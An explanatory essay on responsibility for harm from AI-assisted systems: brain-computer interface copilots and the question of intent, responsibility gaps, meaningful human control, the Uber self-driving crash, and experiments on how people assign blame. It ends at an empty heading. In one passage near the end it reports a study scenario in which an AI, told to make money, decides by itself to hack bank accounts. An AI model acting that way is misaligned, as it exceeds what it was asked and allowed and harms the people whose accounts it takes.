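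According to the 2026 review *Non-Invasive Brain-Computer Interfaces*, the decoder used a neural network to extract features from the EEG and a *Kalman filter* to estimate the intended movement from them. A Kalman filter combines a prediction of the next movement with each new measurement. An AI copilot with a camera then helped infer the goal and guide the cursor or arm.

With the copilot, the unimpaired participants hit 2.1 times as many cursor targets in a given time, and the paralysed participant hit 3.9 times as many. He could complete the block task only with the copilot, succeeding 93% of the time and taking about six and a half minutes.

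These are large improvements, but the study was small and included only one patient, and its tasks did not simulate daily life, as bioengineer Eduardo Fernández points out in Science Media Centre Spain's *AI used to improve brain-computer interfaces for people with paralysis* (2025). He also says that the copilot helps without taking control away from the user. The success rates can't establish that because the researchers assigned the goals, so a copilot that steered towards sensible goals would usually steer towards the right ones. A harder test would have the user secretly choose an unlikely object, or change his mind halfway.

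The success rates also don't show how much the user contributed. They cover his performance with and without the copilot, but not the copilot's performance with random signals in place of his. If the copilot moved most of the blocks correctly on random signals, the 93% would mainly reflect its own ability. If it failed completely on them, both the user and the copilot were necessary.

### Implants leave the laboratory

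Until recently, surgeons implanted BCIs only in research studies. In March 2026 China's regulator registered NEO, a system that reads signals from just outside the brain's protective membrane and helps people move a hand with an external device. *China's BCI Tech Steps Out of the Lab* (王, 2026) calls it the world's first implantable BCI that doctors can prescribe commercially. A patient in Shanghai received the first commercial implant on 13 July, ten years after a car accident impaired their hand.

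American companies are still running trials. In November 2026 Neuralink announced that the US Food and Drug Administration had allowed it to start its first *pivotal* trial, the kind companies use to support an application for approval. Silverman notes in *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* that the implant remains investigational. Neuralink says it has worked with more than 30 participants. 虎嗅网 reports that Synchron's first-generation implant had 10 recipients across two trials, one of whom used it for over five years.

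The evidence on safety is limited. Tu (2026), in *Clinical safety assessment of implanted brain-computer interfaces*, finds that study groups are small and sometimes overlap, and that long-term follow-up is incomplete. Tu also counts losing a function the user has come to depend on as a possible harm. A man who can call for help only through his implant is in danger when it fails, even if the device never makes a wrong movement.

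Implants can now produce speech as well as movement, which makes mistakes harder to identify. In September 2026, the company Paradromics announced that a woman with motor neuron disease had used its implant to speak in real time. She first copied sentences that researchers selected, then progressed to choosing her own words, including in a phone call with her grandchildren. The researchers can count the errors when she copies a sentence because they know what she was trying to say, but only she knows what she meant to say when she speaks freely.

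A speech decoder that favours likely sentences could also have the same problem as in the cup and knife example. If most patients in her position accept an operation, the decoder might output "I want it" when it has only weak evidence that she said "I don't want it". The sentence would sound fluent, and a listener would have no reason to doubt that she meant it.

### Is it the user's action?

One view is that a BCI is a tool like any other. A driver steers a car even though power steering supplies most of the force, and a man who takes a knife with a BCI-controlled arm takes it intentionally if he set out to do so. Burwell and colleagues cite writers who point out that people already absorb tools into their sense of their bodies.

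This view also has a simple account of mistakes. Mehta describes a man, John, who flips a switch to light a room and turns on the heating instead. He meant to flip the switch but not to turn on the heating. However, anyone in the room could have seen John flip the switch. The BCI user's equivalent is an act of imagination that nobody else can observe, and even he may be unsure exactly what he did.

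Philosophers call an action *basic* if someone does it directly and *non-basic* if they do it by doing something else. Raising a hand is basic, and greeting a friend by raising a hand is non-basic. Steinert and colleagues, whose work Mehta discusses, argue that every BCI action is non-basic, since the user moves the arm by performing a separate mental act. They use an account of *disembodied agency* to explain how a user can experience such movements as his own. Mehta objects that this account explains when something feels like an action rather than when it is one. The difference matters if the arm injures someone, because the user's sincere feeling that he did or didn't do it could be wrong.

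Rainey and colleagues distinguish *executory* control, over which goal to pursue and when, from *implementational* control, over how the movement happens. A BCI user may keep executory control but lose much of his implementational control, because he depends on the decoder to turn his imagined movement into a real one. They argue that some BCI movements may therefore resemble involuntary ones, such as blinking.

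Mehta's own account combines two theories of intentional action. Following the philosopher Alfred Mele, it requires that the person's intention accurately represents the movement and that he guides the movement as it happens. Following John Searle, it requires that the intention brings about what was intended in the right way, and not by a fluke. These conditions give different answers for movements that look identical from outside:

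| What happens | Had he decided on it? | Did the result depend on his decision? | Did he do it intentionally? |
|---|---|---|---|
| He decides on the knife, and the arm takes it because of his signal | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| He decides on the knife, but the starting estimate outweighs his signal and the arm takes the cup | No | No | No |
| He imagines taking the knife without deciding to, and the arm takes it | No | No, on what he imagined | No |
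| He decides on the cup, and the arm takes it, as it would have done anyway | Yes | No | Doubtful |

In the last case the user gets what he wanted, but he is like a child on a bus who turns a toy steering wheel left just as the bus turns left. A user can still act when a copilot helps him. If a phone corrects "teh" to "the", the writer still wrote "the" on purpose, because typing a different word would have produced a different result. The test is whether the arm would have done something else if the user had clearly wanted something else.

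A user's control over the interface is easier to test than his state of mind. Engineers can ask him to aim for unlikely objects and count how often he gets them. If a copilot is 95% accurate overall but 10% accurate for unusual requests, he has much less control than one would infer from the overall accuracy.

### Can imagining an act trigger it?

Mehta's *contemplation conundrum* is about the third case in the table. The main example is Noland Arbaugh, the first person to receive a Neuralink implant, who played chess on a livestream in March 2024 after eight years of paralysis. He said that "it just became intuitive for me to imagine the cursor moving". An ordinary player can imagine moving a pawn to d3, then to d4, and decide between them before she moves her hand. A BCI user makes the move by imagining it, so the device might act on a move he was only considering.

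The argument can be set out in steps:

1. To play d3, the user has to form an intended image of the move. Call this mental act X.
2. X has two parts. In Xα he considers possible moves, and in Xβ he imagines the one he has chosen.
3. Both parts activate overlapping brain areas, and no known marker separates an intention to act from mere imagery.
4. The decoder acts on whatever pattern crosses its threshold, so it may act on Xα.
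5. The resulting movement does not carry out what he had decided. Mehta calls it voluntary but unintentional.

Step 3 relies partly on research into the *readiness potential*, an EEG signal that appears up to a second before a movement. Mehta cites findings that the signal looks the same when people only imagine moving. This is good reason to doubt that this signal can reveal a decision, but it doesn't rule out that some combination of signals could.

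Chess may also be a poor example. Arbaugh described imagining the cursor moving, and someone can think about the merits of d4 without imagining a cursor moving to the pawn. Playing the move usually takes two selections, the piece and then the square, so a stray thought would have to resemble the whole sequence. The problem seems more serious for decoders that read goals. Mehta cites work by Aflalo and colleagues in which signals from the posterior parietal cortex, an area involved in planning movements, could control both the path and the goal of a robotic limb. If a decoder read the goal "take the knife" directly, thinking about cutting bread might trigger it.

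The label in step 5 is also questionable. Mehta defines a voluntary action as one where the person determines whether, when and how to do it. A user whose arm moves while he is still making up his mind has determined none of these. It would be more accurate to say that he was thinking voluntarily and his thinking caused an involuntary movement. The label matters because people are much readier to blame someone for a voluntary act.

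One reply to this problem is that an intended movement might produce a more vivid mental image and a stronger signal than an idle thought, so a higher threshold would separate the two. Mehta answers that vividness varies greatly between people and that no study has shown that it indicates intention. If people with *aphantasia*, who cannot form mental pictures at will, can operate a BCI, researchers might learn from them which signals accompany a decision without a picture.

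A higher threshold would still reduce the problem, but the decoder would also miss more of the moves a player wants to make. Suppose he considers five moves before each one he makes, and each move he considers has a 5% chance of triggering the decoder. The chance that at least one triggers it is 1 − 0.95<sup>5</sup>, or 23%. If a higher threshold lowers the 5% to 1%, the 23% falls to 5%.

A separate confirmation should work better. Zou, Gamez and colleagues gave a BCI user a "click" command to stop a car, in addition to cursor control. If the player had to click before each move took effect, and had a 2% chance of clicking by accident while considering one, a thought that triggered the decoder 5% of the time would produce a move only 0.1% of the time. This assumes the two errors are independent, which they may not be if he imagines the click as part of the move.

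Even if unwanted movements are rare, the conundrum can also limit users' freedom of thought, because those who fear such movements may try not to think about certain things. Mehta notes that he cannot contemplate his options as freely as an ordinary player can. Similarly, someone with a BCI-controlled arm may have to avoid imagining the knife whenever a visitor is near the table.

### Does it feel like his own action?

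The *sense of agency* is the feeling of having done something oneself. Researchers measure it explicitly, by asking people, or implicitly, for example by how close in time an action and its effect seem. Mehta describes an experiment by Bertoni and colleagues in which both kinds of measure depended on the timing of slow brain waves in motor areas up to half a second before a movement began. People therefore seem to judge whether a movement was their own partly from brain activity they cannot observe.

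Mehta treats this as further evidence that there is no distinct signal for intention. But the experiment concerned people's judgments about whether they had acted. It can help explain why a movement feels like one's own, which is a different question from whether the person had decided to make it.

Researchers have rarely studied how BCI users experience their own actions. Kögel and colleagues found 73 studies of BCIs that used surveys, interviews or similar methods, and 58 of these involved people who had used one. Most measured practical matters such as speed, accuracy, satisfaction and workload, and few looked closely at how users saw themselves. The search ended in May 2017, before the current AI copilots appeared.

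Copilots could make the feeling of control less reliable. If the arm goes smoothly where the user wanted, he may feel that he is controlling it well, even though his signals matter less than before. The students who sorted rectangles for Douer and Meyer could see the system's advice as a red or green light, but a user may not be able to tell a copilot's contribution from his own. Researchers could test this by varying how much the copilot contributes without telling users, and asking them how much control they had.

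### Users and the public disagree

Schmid, Friedrich and colleagues surveyed people in Germany and found strong support for the view that users are responsible for what they do through a BCI, and that these are still human actions. But in a separate study by the same team, users tended to deny responsibility, at least for actions that failed or did harm. Coenen (2022) summarises both findings in *Understanding Technology, Changing the World*, along with the team's conclusion that there should be consistent rules for assigning responsibility.

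Users may deny intending harmful actions more often than harmless ones because people like to take credit for successes and blame the equipment for failures, but these denials may also be accurate. Suppose a BCI carries out 900 of a user's 1,000 commands as intended and gets 100 wrong. If 1% of the intended actions and 20% of the wrong ones cause harm, there will be 9 harmful actions that he intended and 20 that he did not. He would be right to deny intending 69% of the harmful actions, even though he intended most of the harmless ones.

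The two groups may also mean different things by responsibility. Members of the public may be thinking of the user's duty to look after the device, while users who deny responsibility may mean only that they didn't choose the movement.

Other people's opinions may in turn affect how users behave. Kögel and colleagues describe interviews and a focus group with 15 people who had electrodes implanted for deep brain stimulation. When researchers asked about a future BCI-controlled version, one concern was that users might feel less accountable if others blamed the device for their behaviour. But blaming the user for everything could discourage disabled people from using a device that would help them.

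### Who is liable for the harm?

The question of intent now applies to cars as well as to cups and knives. In *Control of a commercially available vehicle by a tetraplegic human*, Zou, Gamez and colleagues (2025) report that a BCI user in California remotely drove a Ford Mustang Mach-E in Michigan, on a closed test site and an obstacle course. After the team added the click command for braking, the user drove through a simulated town with traffic as well as people without paralysis did. If someone drove such a car on a public road and hit a cyclist, we would need to know whether the driver intended the command that caused the collision.

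Criminal law usually requires an act as well as a guilty mind, and lawyers have traditionally defined an act as a willed bodily movement. On a literal reading, someone who deliberately used a BCI to run over an enemy would not have acted, because no part of his body moved. A court seems unlikely to acquit him for that reason, but Rainey and colleagues propose amending the definition to cover movements that a device carries out.

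The amendment would have to exclude mere thoughts. People are free to imagine crimes, and a BCI user who imagined swerving at the cyclist without deciding to do so had no intention to harm. This might be difficult to prove, because the device's records would show a signal that crossed the threshold, and on Mehta's account nothing in that signal would reveal whether the user had decided to swerve.

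A BCI user's earlier choices may be easier to judge than his intent. If a driver who knows he has seizures loses consciousness at the wheel, the crash is involuntary, but he chose to drive. Similarly, a BCI user may be at fault for driving after his decoder has started to misread him, even if he never intended the movement that caused the crash.

A negligence claim against the user would depend largely on what he could foresee and which precautions he could take. If he had noticed that the decoder became unreliable when he was tired, he could have foreseen a crash late at night. If only the manufacturer knew this and never told him, he couldn't have foreseen the crash, and the manufacturer is the more natural defendant.

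Precautions might include recalibrating the decoder, turning on a confirmation step and keeping a stop command available. The burden they place on the user matters too. Burwell and colleagues report that training can be a physical, emotional and financial burden on users and their families. A user could reasonably be expected to confirm every command that involves a knife, but if he had to confirm every movement, he might lose much of the benefit of having the arm. Some precautions are also unavailable at the moment of danger. Burwell and colleagues give the example of a BCI wheelchair that fails while its user, who can't get out and push it, is crossing a street.

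The injured person might instead sue the manufacturer under *product liability*, which in many legal systems makes manufacturers pay for harm from a defective product without proof that they were careless. A broken wire in an implant would be a fairly straightforward defect. A misreading by the decoder is harder to classify, because even a very good decoder will sometimes be wrong, so one error doesn't prove a defect.

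The claimant would do better to argue that the design was defective because a safer one was available. If the man wanted the knife but the arm took the cup and spilled hot tea on a visitor, an investigator with full records could rerun the decoder with equal starting probabilities. The decoder would then give the knife 75% and the cup 25%, so the starting estimate of 0.8 for the cup was a but-for cause of the spill. But that estimate also makes the arm right more often overall, so using it was not clearly a fault. The manufacturer is easier to criticise for letting the arm pick up hot tea at 57% confidence without asking the user.

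The user may be able to blame the decoder for misreading him, while the manufacturer may be able to blame the user for letting his attention wander or changing his mind. Whether anyone deserves blame is part of a wider dispute about responsibility gaps. But compensation need not depend on settling that dispute, since a legislature could require insurance for BCI vehicles as it does for ordinary cars.

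Better records would settle some of these disputes. The device could store the decoded signal, the copilot's estimate and the final command separately, along with the version of the decoder in use. Tu proposes that clinics follow a set procedure to confirm and attribute problems with implants, and these records could form part of it. The records would not show what the user had decided, and he might reasonably object to having his brain activity stored for others to examine. A confirmation step avoids some of this difficulty because it records the user's choice without requiring anyone to interpret the thoughts that came before it.

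## Can there be a harm for which nobody is responsible?

When a brain-computer interface misreads its user's brain signals and the resulting movement hurts somebody, the user may not have intended the movement and the manufacturer may have been unable to foresee the error. It seems unfair to hold either responsible. Philosophers call such a case a *responsibility gap*.

### Matthias's argument

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argued that machines which learn while in use create these gaps. His argument runs roughly as follows:

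1. A person is responsible for what a machine does only if she knows the relevant facts and has enough control over it.
2. Some machines change their own behaviour in use, in ways that neither the manufacturer nor the operator can predict.
3. Nobody therefore has enough knowledge of these machines, or control over them, to be responsible for everything they do.
4. So nobody is responsible for some of the harm they cause.

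One of his examples is a lift in an office tower that learns from its passengers' movements. It leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses a meeting at great cost. With an ordinary lift, the operator is responsible if it works as specified, and the manufacturer is responsible if it doesn't. The learning lift fits neither case because it improves by trial and error. Some mistakes are therefore part of how it is supposed to work, and the manufacturer could not have predicted this one. An adaptive BCI decoder raises a similar problem because it also learns during use.

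Matthias mostly treats moral and legal responsibility together, but the law can require compensation without blame, so his conclusion is broader than his argument supports.

### Is it enough to foresee the risk?

The step from 2 to 3 is the weakest. A drunk driver can't predict whom he will hit, or whether he will hit anyone, but we hold him responsible because he knew he was putting people in danger. *Recklessness* means knowingly taking an unreasonable risk, and *negligence* means failing to take reasonable care. Someone can be guilty of either without being able to predict the particular harm.

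In a footnote, Matthias rejects statistical prediction because knowing that 97% of lifts work almost perfectly is no guarantee against errors. But we don't usually require a guarantee before holding people responsible. He also concedes that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling the lifts without a proper warning. He regards this as a separate point, though his critics consider it close to the main one.

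Matthias's medical example has a similar problem. The designers of a program that looks for lung cancer in biopsies made it very unlikely to miss a cancer, which also meant more false alarms. Matthias thinks the programmer is not responsible for the false alarms if everyone knows the program's limitations. It seems more natural to say that the programmer is responsible for them and had a good reason to accept them. A healthy patient who was told he had cancer could reasonably ask what that reason was.

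The philosopher Peter Königs has challenged believers in responsibility gaps to specify when such gaps occur and why they would be bad. Daniel Tigard thinks our ways of holding people responsible are flexible enough to cover new technology, so he denies that it creates a gap. Another reply is that designers, managers and users can share responsibility for a harm that none of them controlled, when each contributed to the harm through a small failing.

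These replies cover most cases, but some unpredictable harms remain. Suppose a radiology program keeps learning from signed reports and begins to miss a rare tumour. The developer tested it thoroughly, the hospital audits it every month, and the radiologist reads each film carefully. If a patient's tumour goes unnoticed between two audits, nobody deserves blame, because nobody was careless.

However, the same can happen with technology that doesn't learn. Matthias himself describes a technician who loses a remote-controlled Mars rover in a sandstorm because radio signals take 20 minutes to arrive. Nobody is to blame, and society bears the cost. Learning machines may make such cases more common. If a manufacturer sold a product knowing that it would make some mistakes, it also seems fair to ask the manufacturer to justify that decision and help pay for the harm, even if the decision was reasonable.

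Baum and colleagues develop this idea for people who set rules for AI agents. Under what they call *strict moral answerability*, a person must explain and justify her rules when the agent causes harm, even if she was not at fault, because she had the chance to take precautions. If the research leader's agent sends an unpublished manuscript to the wrong person, she must answer for how well her rules protected confidential work, whether or not she could have foreseen that message. They argue that this closes the gap. It ensures that somebody owes an explanation, but there may still be nobody to blame if her rules were good.

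### Does it help to put a user in the loop?

Matthias dismisses the obvious solution of having an expert check every result and take responsibility for it, arguing that nobody would need the machine if an expert were always available. But the MASAI breast-screening trial suggests that experts can benefit from a machine even when they are available to supervise it.

His better objection is that a person cannot supervise a machine that has information she lacks or acts too fast for her to follow. She may be in the loop but have no way of knowing when to refuse.

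*Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* (Kozlovski, 2025) discusses an example of such a harm. Herbert, a human resources executive, rejects April's job application because a hiring program recommended rejecting it. The program is biased against Black women, but it is accredited and Herbert has good reason to trust it. He made the decision, and April would have stayed in the running if he had ignored the advice. But he didn't know that he was discriminating against her, and the program gave no reasons he could have checked.

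Kozlovski separates *accountability*, which means being open to blame or praise, from *answerability*, which means being in a position to explain a decision. Herbert doesn't seem accountable for the discrimination. He is only partly answerable, since he can explain why he trusted the program but not why it ranked April so low. Having him in the loop gave April someone to complain to but did little to protect her. Whoever accredited the program may have more to explain.

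### What counts as meaningful control?

The phrase *meaningful human control* comes from the debate over autonomous weapons, where critics worried that a person might formally control a weapon without being able to supervise it. The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven turned the idea into a general theory in 2018. On their account, a system is under meaningful human control if it meets two conditions.

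*Tracking* means that the system responds to the human reasons that matter in the situation. According to Baum and colleagues, a system tracks a reason if it would have behaved differently had the reason been different. For example, a self-driving car tracks a reason for braking if it slows down for a child but would not have slowed down for a plastic bag.

*Tracing* means that at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands what it can do and appreciates their own moral responsibility for it. Kozlovski points out that the theory leaves open, by design, how much this person must understand. A driver may need to know only how a car usually behaves, whereas an engineer may need to know why it behaves that way.

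The "system" includes people, rules and surroundings as well as the machine, so a car might be under meaningful human control on a closed track but not on a city street. The theory leaves open whether responsibility gaps exist. It is meant to help people design systems in which responsibility is clear.

Tracking can be hard to assess when reasons conflict. Kozlovski argues that the reasons sometimes don't favour any single action, and that such cases have received too little attention in the theory. If two ways of balancing safety against speed are equally defensible, a system that responds to all the relevant reasons could use either.

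Sterz and others (2024), as Chiodo and colleagues summarise them, set four conditions for effective human oversight of a machine. The overseer must understand the system adequately, have the power to intervene effectively, have enough self-control to act on her own judgment, and have intentions that fit the purpose of the oversight. Herbert had the power to ignore the program, but he did not understand it well enough to know when he should.

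### The Uber crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car owned by Uber killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo SUV that Uber had fitted with its own driving software. Rafaela Vasquez sat in the driver's seat to watch the road and take over in an emergency, so she was on the loop.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent US agency, investigated the crash. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives this sequence:

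| Seconds before impact | Car | Driver |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Travelling at 44 mph | Looks down |
| 5.6 | Detects Herzberg and classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 to 1.5 | Switches between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other" | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Predicts a collision but holds off braking | Looking down |
| About 1 | Still holding off | Looks up |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans to slow down gradually | Looking at the road |
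| 0.02 | Travelling at 39 mph | Starts to steer left |

The software discarded Herzberg's earlier positions each time it reclassified her, so it did not detect that she was crossing the road. It also could not assign the goal of crossing the road to a pedestrian who was not at a crosswalk.

When the software finally predicted a collision, it waited one second before braking. Uber had designed this delay for emergencies so that the car wouldn't brake violently for false alarms, and it relied on the driver to handle real emergencies. The car did not warn her when the delay began. By the time the alert sounded, the car was about 12 feet from Herzberg. Even then the software would not brake hard, because Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to make an unavoidable crash less severe.

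### Could people have foreseen it?

The crash doesn't fit Matthias's argument well, although it is often described as a responsibility gap. The unstable classifications may have come from machine learning, but engineers decided to discard a pedestrian's earlier positions and to delay emergency braking. They could examine and change both choices, and Uber later did. In its simulation of the crash with the new software, the car braked more than four seconds before the original impact and avoided Herzberg.

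Uber also had good reason to expect both failures. Bruce Landsberg, the NTSB's vice chairman, called the sequence of events "predictable except for the exact time and place". Uber's test drivers regularly met pedestrians crossing away from crosswalks, and the company used moving dummies to train drivers for this. Between April 2017 and February 2018, it caught 18 drivers breaking its ban on phones. It retrained nine and dismissed the other nine.

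The company nevertheless removed or lacked several safeguards. It had originally put two people in each car, but about five months before the crash it gave both jobs to the driver. It had cameras facing the drivers but rarely checked the recordings, and investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed Vasquez's recordings before the crash. It had no safety division, and its head of operations was also its safety manager, despite having no experience in safety management.

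Uber had also set Volvo's collision warning and emergency braking to switch off whenever Uber's software was driving. It did this because the two companies' radars could interfere with each other, a problem it solved after the crash by changing its radar's frequency. Volvo simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements. With its automatic braking on, the car would have avoided her in 17 of them and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, but an independent track test also showed that the braking would have prevented the collision or greatly reduced the car's speed.

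The missing warning may have mattered as much as the missing automatic braking. In Volvo's simulation, the warning would have sounded 2.5 seconds before impact. The car was then about 160 feet away and, with full braking, could have stopped in about 70. Even a distracted driver would have had just over a second to look up and start braking.

So an attentive driver, better tracking software or Volvo's braking system would each very likely have prevented Herzberg's death, even if nothing else had changed. Under Chockler and Halpern's measure, each of these failures would then have a degree of responsibility of 1. The problem for a court is dividing blame among several people at fault, rather than finding anyone to blame.

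### Was the car under meaningful control?

The car failed the tracking condition. The reason to brake was that a person was walking into its path, and she had the same claim to safety whether or not there was a crosswalk. The software could predict a crossing more readily at a crosswalk than elsewhere, so its response depended partly on whether there was a crosswalk, which should not have mattered.

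The delay in emergency braking is harder to judge, because sudden braking can hurt people too. In 25 of the 37 earlier crashes and incidents involving Uber's cars in autonomous mode, another vehicle rear-ended the test car, although these collisions may not have followed false alarms. Uber's engineers therefore had to weigh the risk of braking unnecessarily against the risk of braking too late. But that doesn't explain why the car didn't warn the driver during the delay, since an unnecessary beep is much less dangerous than unnecessary braking.

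It is less clear whether the tracing condition was met. Vasquez had taken a three-week training course that covered the software's limitations, and she had completed the route 73 times with the car driving itself. She knew that watching the road was her responsibility. But Kozlovski notes that a company can't satisfy the condition simply by naming the safety driver as responsible. The driver also needs suitable training and a system that makes the job practical to do.

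Judged by the conditions from Sterz and others, Vasquez fell short most clearly in self-control. She looked down towards the bottom of the centre console for 34% of the time that the car was moving. She had the power to intervene, because touching the brake or the steering wheel would have given her control at once. Her understanding was probably adequate for the task, although the car gave her no sign that it had failed to recognise a pedestrian.

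But Uber should not have depended so heavily on the operator's self-control. The NTSB reviewed research on *automation complacency*, the tendency to stop monitoring a machine properly because it rarely fails. People are very poor at such monitoring, and they get worse as the machine gets more reliable. A second person in the car or an alarm that sounded when she looked away could have helped her stay attentive. Uber introduced both after the crash.

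### Who faced prosecution?

Uber soon reached a settlement with Herzberg's family and closed its Arizona testing programme (Fortune, 2019). The local prosecutor's office had previously worked with the company, so it passed the case to Sheila Polk, the attorney for a neighbouring county. In her letter returning the case, Polk (2019) concluded that there was "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber and recommended that the police investigate Vasquez further.

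Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in September 2020. According to Newsday (2023), she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment in July 2023 and received three years of supervised probation. Her lawyer argued that Uber shared the blame, and that a crash was inevitable once the company put her in the car without a second employee. The prosecutor replied that she had "one job and one job only", which was to watch the road.

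The anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls a person in this position a *moral crumple zone*. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, the person nearest to a failure takes the blame, which protects the machine and the organisation behind it, even though she had little control over what went wrong. Chiodo and colleagues warn that a faulty system can then stay in use because everyone treats the failure as hers.

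The prosecutions fit this description, since Vasquez was convicted and Uber never faced criminal charges. The rest of the aftermath fits less well, because Uber paid a settlement, lost permission to test in Arizona and had to change its software and safety procedures. Vasquez also had more control than the phrase suggests. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start to respond in time to prevent the crash.

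### The case against the driver

*Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, a commentary in the Arizona State Law Journal, asks whether anyone could reasonably be expected to respond instantly in such a situation. Nobody could have responded usefully to an alert 0.2 seconds before impact. But Vasquez's duty was to watch the road throughout the journey, and if she had done so, she would not have needed to respond instantly.

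The argument that she was at fault doesn't require that she alone was at fault. She had a clear duty she could perform, and she knew that Uber banned phones in moving cars. According to records, her account streamed a television programme for the whole journey. Uber's failures made her inattention more dangerous but did not make her look away. Uber can deserve a great deal of blame without reducing hers to nothing, because blame is not a fixed quantity.

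Automation complacency is a partial excuse. It explains why someone's attention might drift after an hour of watching a car drive itself well, and anyone in the same position might have lapsed too. It is a weaker excuse for starting a television programme before the car has reached a public road.

Her lawyers disputed that she was watching the programme. They said it was playing on her own phone on the passenger seat while she looked at a work messaging app on a company phone on her knee. She had earlier told investigators that she was using the car's tablet, but its records showed no such activity. If Uber had expected drivers to read messages while the car was moving, it would deserve more of the blame for her distraction, though she would still have known that she was not watching the road.

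However, the NTSB's estimate of two to four seconds may be generous for someone in her role. It describes how an attentive driver would react, but Vasquez was supervising a car meant to avoid pedestrians by itself. Uber expected its test drivers to intervene only when a collision was imminent. An attentive supervisor might have seen Herzberg, waited for the car to brake, and realised too late that it would not. Blaming that supervisor would be a much clearer example of a moral crumple zone.

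## Whom do people blame?

Rafaela Vasquez pleaded guilty, so no jury had to divide the blame for Elaine Herzberg's death between her and Uber. Researchers study such judgments with *vignettes*, short invented cases in which they change one detail at a time. The results suggest that people blame a user who had any chance to step in, and that mock jurors judge a doctor especially harshly for overruling a machine that turns out to be right.

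### A nurse and a triage program

*In the loop, out of sync* (2026) reports two experiments about a hospital program that wrongly gives an incoming patient low priority. The patient dies a preventable death. Participants rated how responsible they considered the program, the nurse who operated it, the IT staff who designed it and the board that commissioned it.

In the first experiment, 260 people each read one of three versions. The nurse had to authorise the program's decisions (in the loop), could intervene when necessary (on the loop), or had no control once the program was running (out of the loop). Participants held her about equally responsible in and on the loop, but much less responsible out of it, by more than 1.39 standard deviations. If the ratings followed bell curves, someone who read that she was in or on the loop would rate her as more responsible than someone who read that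 she was out of it at least 84% of the time.

Ratings of the IT staff and the board also changed, presumably upwards, when the nurse was out of the loop. Ratings of the program stayed about the same in all three versions.

The difference between a gate and a switch therefore had little effect on blame, although Baum and Laux consider it very important. People may have considered only whether the nurse could have prevented the death, which she could have done in either role. Chockler and Halpern's measure doesn't distinguish between the roles either, since a signature and a failure to veto both score 1.

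The experiment could have missed a modest difference, though. With about 87 people per version, it had a good chance of detecting a difference only if it was roughly 0.4 standard deviations or more. Each participant also saw just one version, and people who compared the two roles side by side might distinguish between them.

The second experiment, with 520 people, also varied whether the program met the tracking and tracing conditions for meaningful human control. Participants held the IT staff and the board more responsible when it did not meet them. The abstract calls this effect pronounced, but it accounted for only about 2% of the variation in ratings of the IT staff and 3% for the board. Participants did not hold the nurse any less responsible, even though a badly designed program would presumably have made its mistake harder for her to catch.

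Other studies also find that people blame users for failing to use control they hardly had. *The existence of manual mode increases human blame for AI mistakes*, by Arnestad, Meyers and colleagues, reports that people blame a human more for an AI's mistake if the human could in theory have taken control. TU Delft's *AiTech paper on Meaningful Human Control published in AI and Ethics* describes an experiment on partly automated cars. Participants mainly blamed the driver for crashes, although they recognised that automation had made the driver less able to avoid them. A company that adds an override button may therefore protect itself from blame more than it helps the user.

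People don't always judge the machine more leniently, however. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), participants judged scenarios in which a human told an AI to make money, or an AI told a human to, and the one instructed decided on its own to do so by hacking bank accounts. Participants put more of the blame on whichever party did the hacking.

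### How responsible do users feel?

Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026), in *Don't blame me*, tested whether users feel less responsible when a machine limits their choices. They asked 274 people to supervise an autonomous delivery drone in ten short videos. In each video, the drone met a problem such as bad weather and handed control to the participant. Six possible actions then appeared, and the participant had seven seconds to choose one or reject them all. A simulated AI greyed out unsafe actions, leaving some participants with six to choose from and others with four, two or one.

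The right action was available in each of the first nine flights, but in the tenth every action led to a crash, so that every participant experienced at least one. Participants then rated statements such as "I was responsible for the crash of the drone" from 1 to 7.

People with one available action felt less responsible than those with two, four or six. They also felt they had contributed less to the crash and known less about it. The other three groups did not differ significantly from one another.

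Accuracy followed the same pattern. The one-action group made better and faster decisions than the others, but reducing six options to four or two brought no significant improvement. Faas and colleagues conclude that designers can remove bad options without reducing users' sense of responsibility, provided a meaningful choice remains. Their results support this, but removing options improved safety only when users had no meaningful choice left.

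The one-action group could still reject the AI's choice, which puts it in Chiodo and colleagues' category of trivial monitoring. Participants rejected every action in only 50 of 2,800 decisions, by the paper's counts for each group, although the figure in its discussion is 44. Rejecting everything could not save the drone, so it was hardly a real alternative.

The ratings are difficult to interpret. Participants with several options felt more responsible than the others for the final crash, even though nobody could have prevented it. They had also probably crashed more drones earlier by choosing badly, and those mistakes may have affected their answers. A cleaner test would compare people who had crashed equally often. The participants were also novices, and no real drone was at risk.

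Working with an AI can also make people feel more responsible. In *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026) ran four studies with 1,801 people. Participants considered a story about a bank team that did something wrong while processing loan applications, such as discriminating against applicants. The team was either two people or a person and an AI, and the story left it unclear which member was at fault.

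In the first study, participants imagined being on the team and rated their own responsibility on a 100-point scale. The average was 48 with an AI teammate and 41 with a human one. The gap was between 9 and 14 points in the later studies. In the fourth study, participants judged either themselves or someone else:

| Person judged | With an AI teammate | With a human teammate |
|---|---|---|
| Oneself | 56 | 45 |
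| Someone else | 64 | 55 |

People blamed themselves less than they blamed others, but having an AI teammate raised both ratings by about the same amount. Nyilasy and colleagues think blame increases because people see an AI as less free to choose than a human colleague.

People may give most responsibility to whoever appears to have had a choice. That explanation could also fit the drone study. A loan officer seems freer than her AI teammate, whereas a drone supervisor with only one available action has little freedom. But the loan studies were not preregistered, all used the same bank setting, and asked people to imagine a mistake they had not made.

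### When the AI was right and the radiologist was wrong

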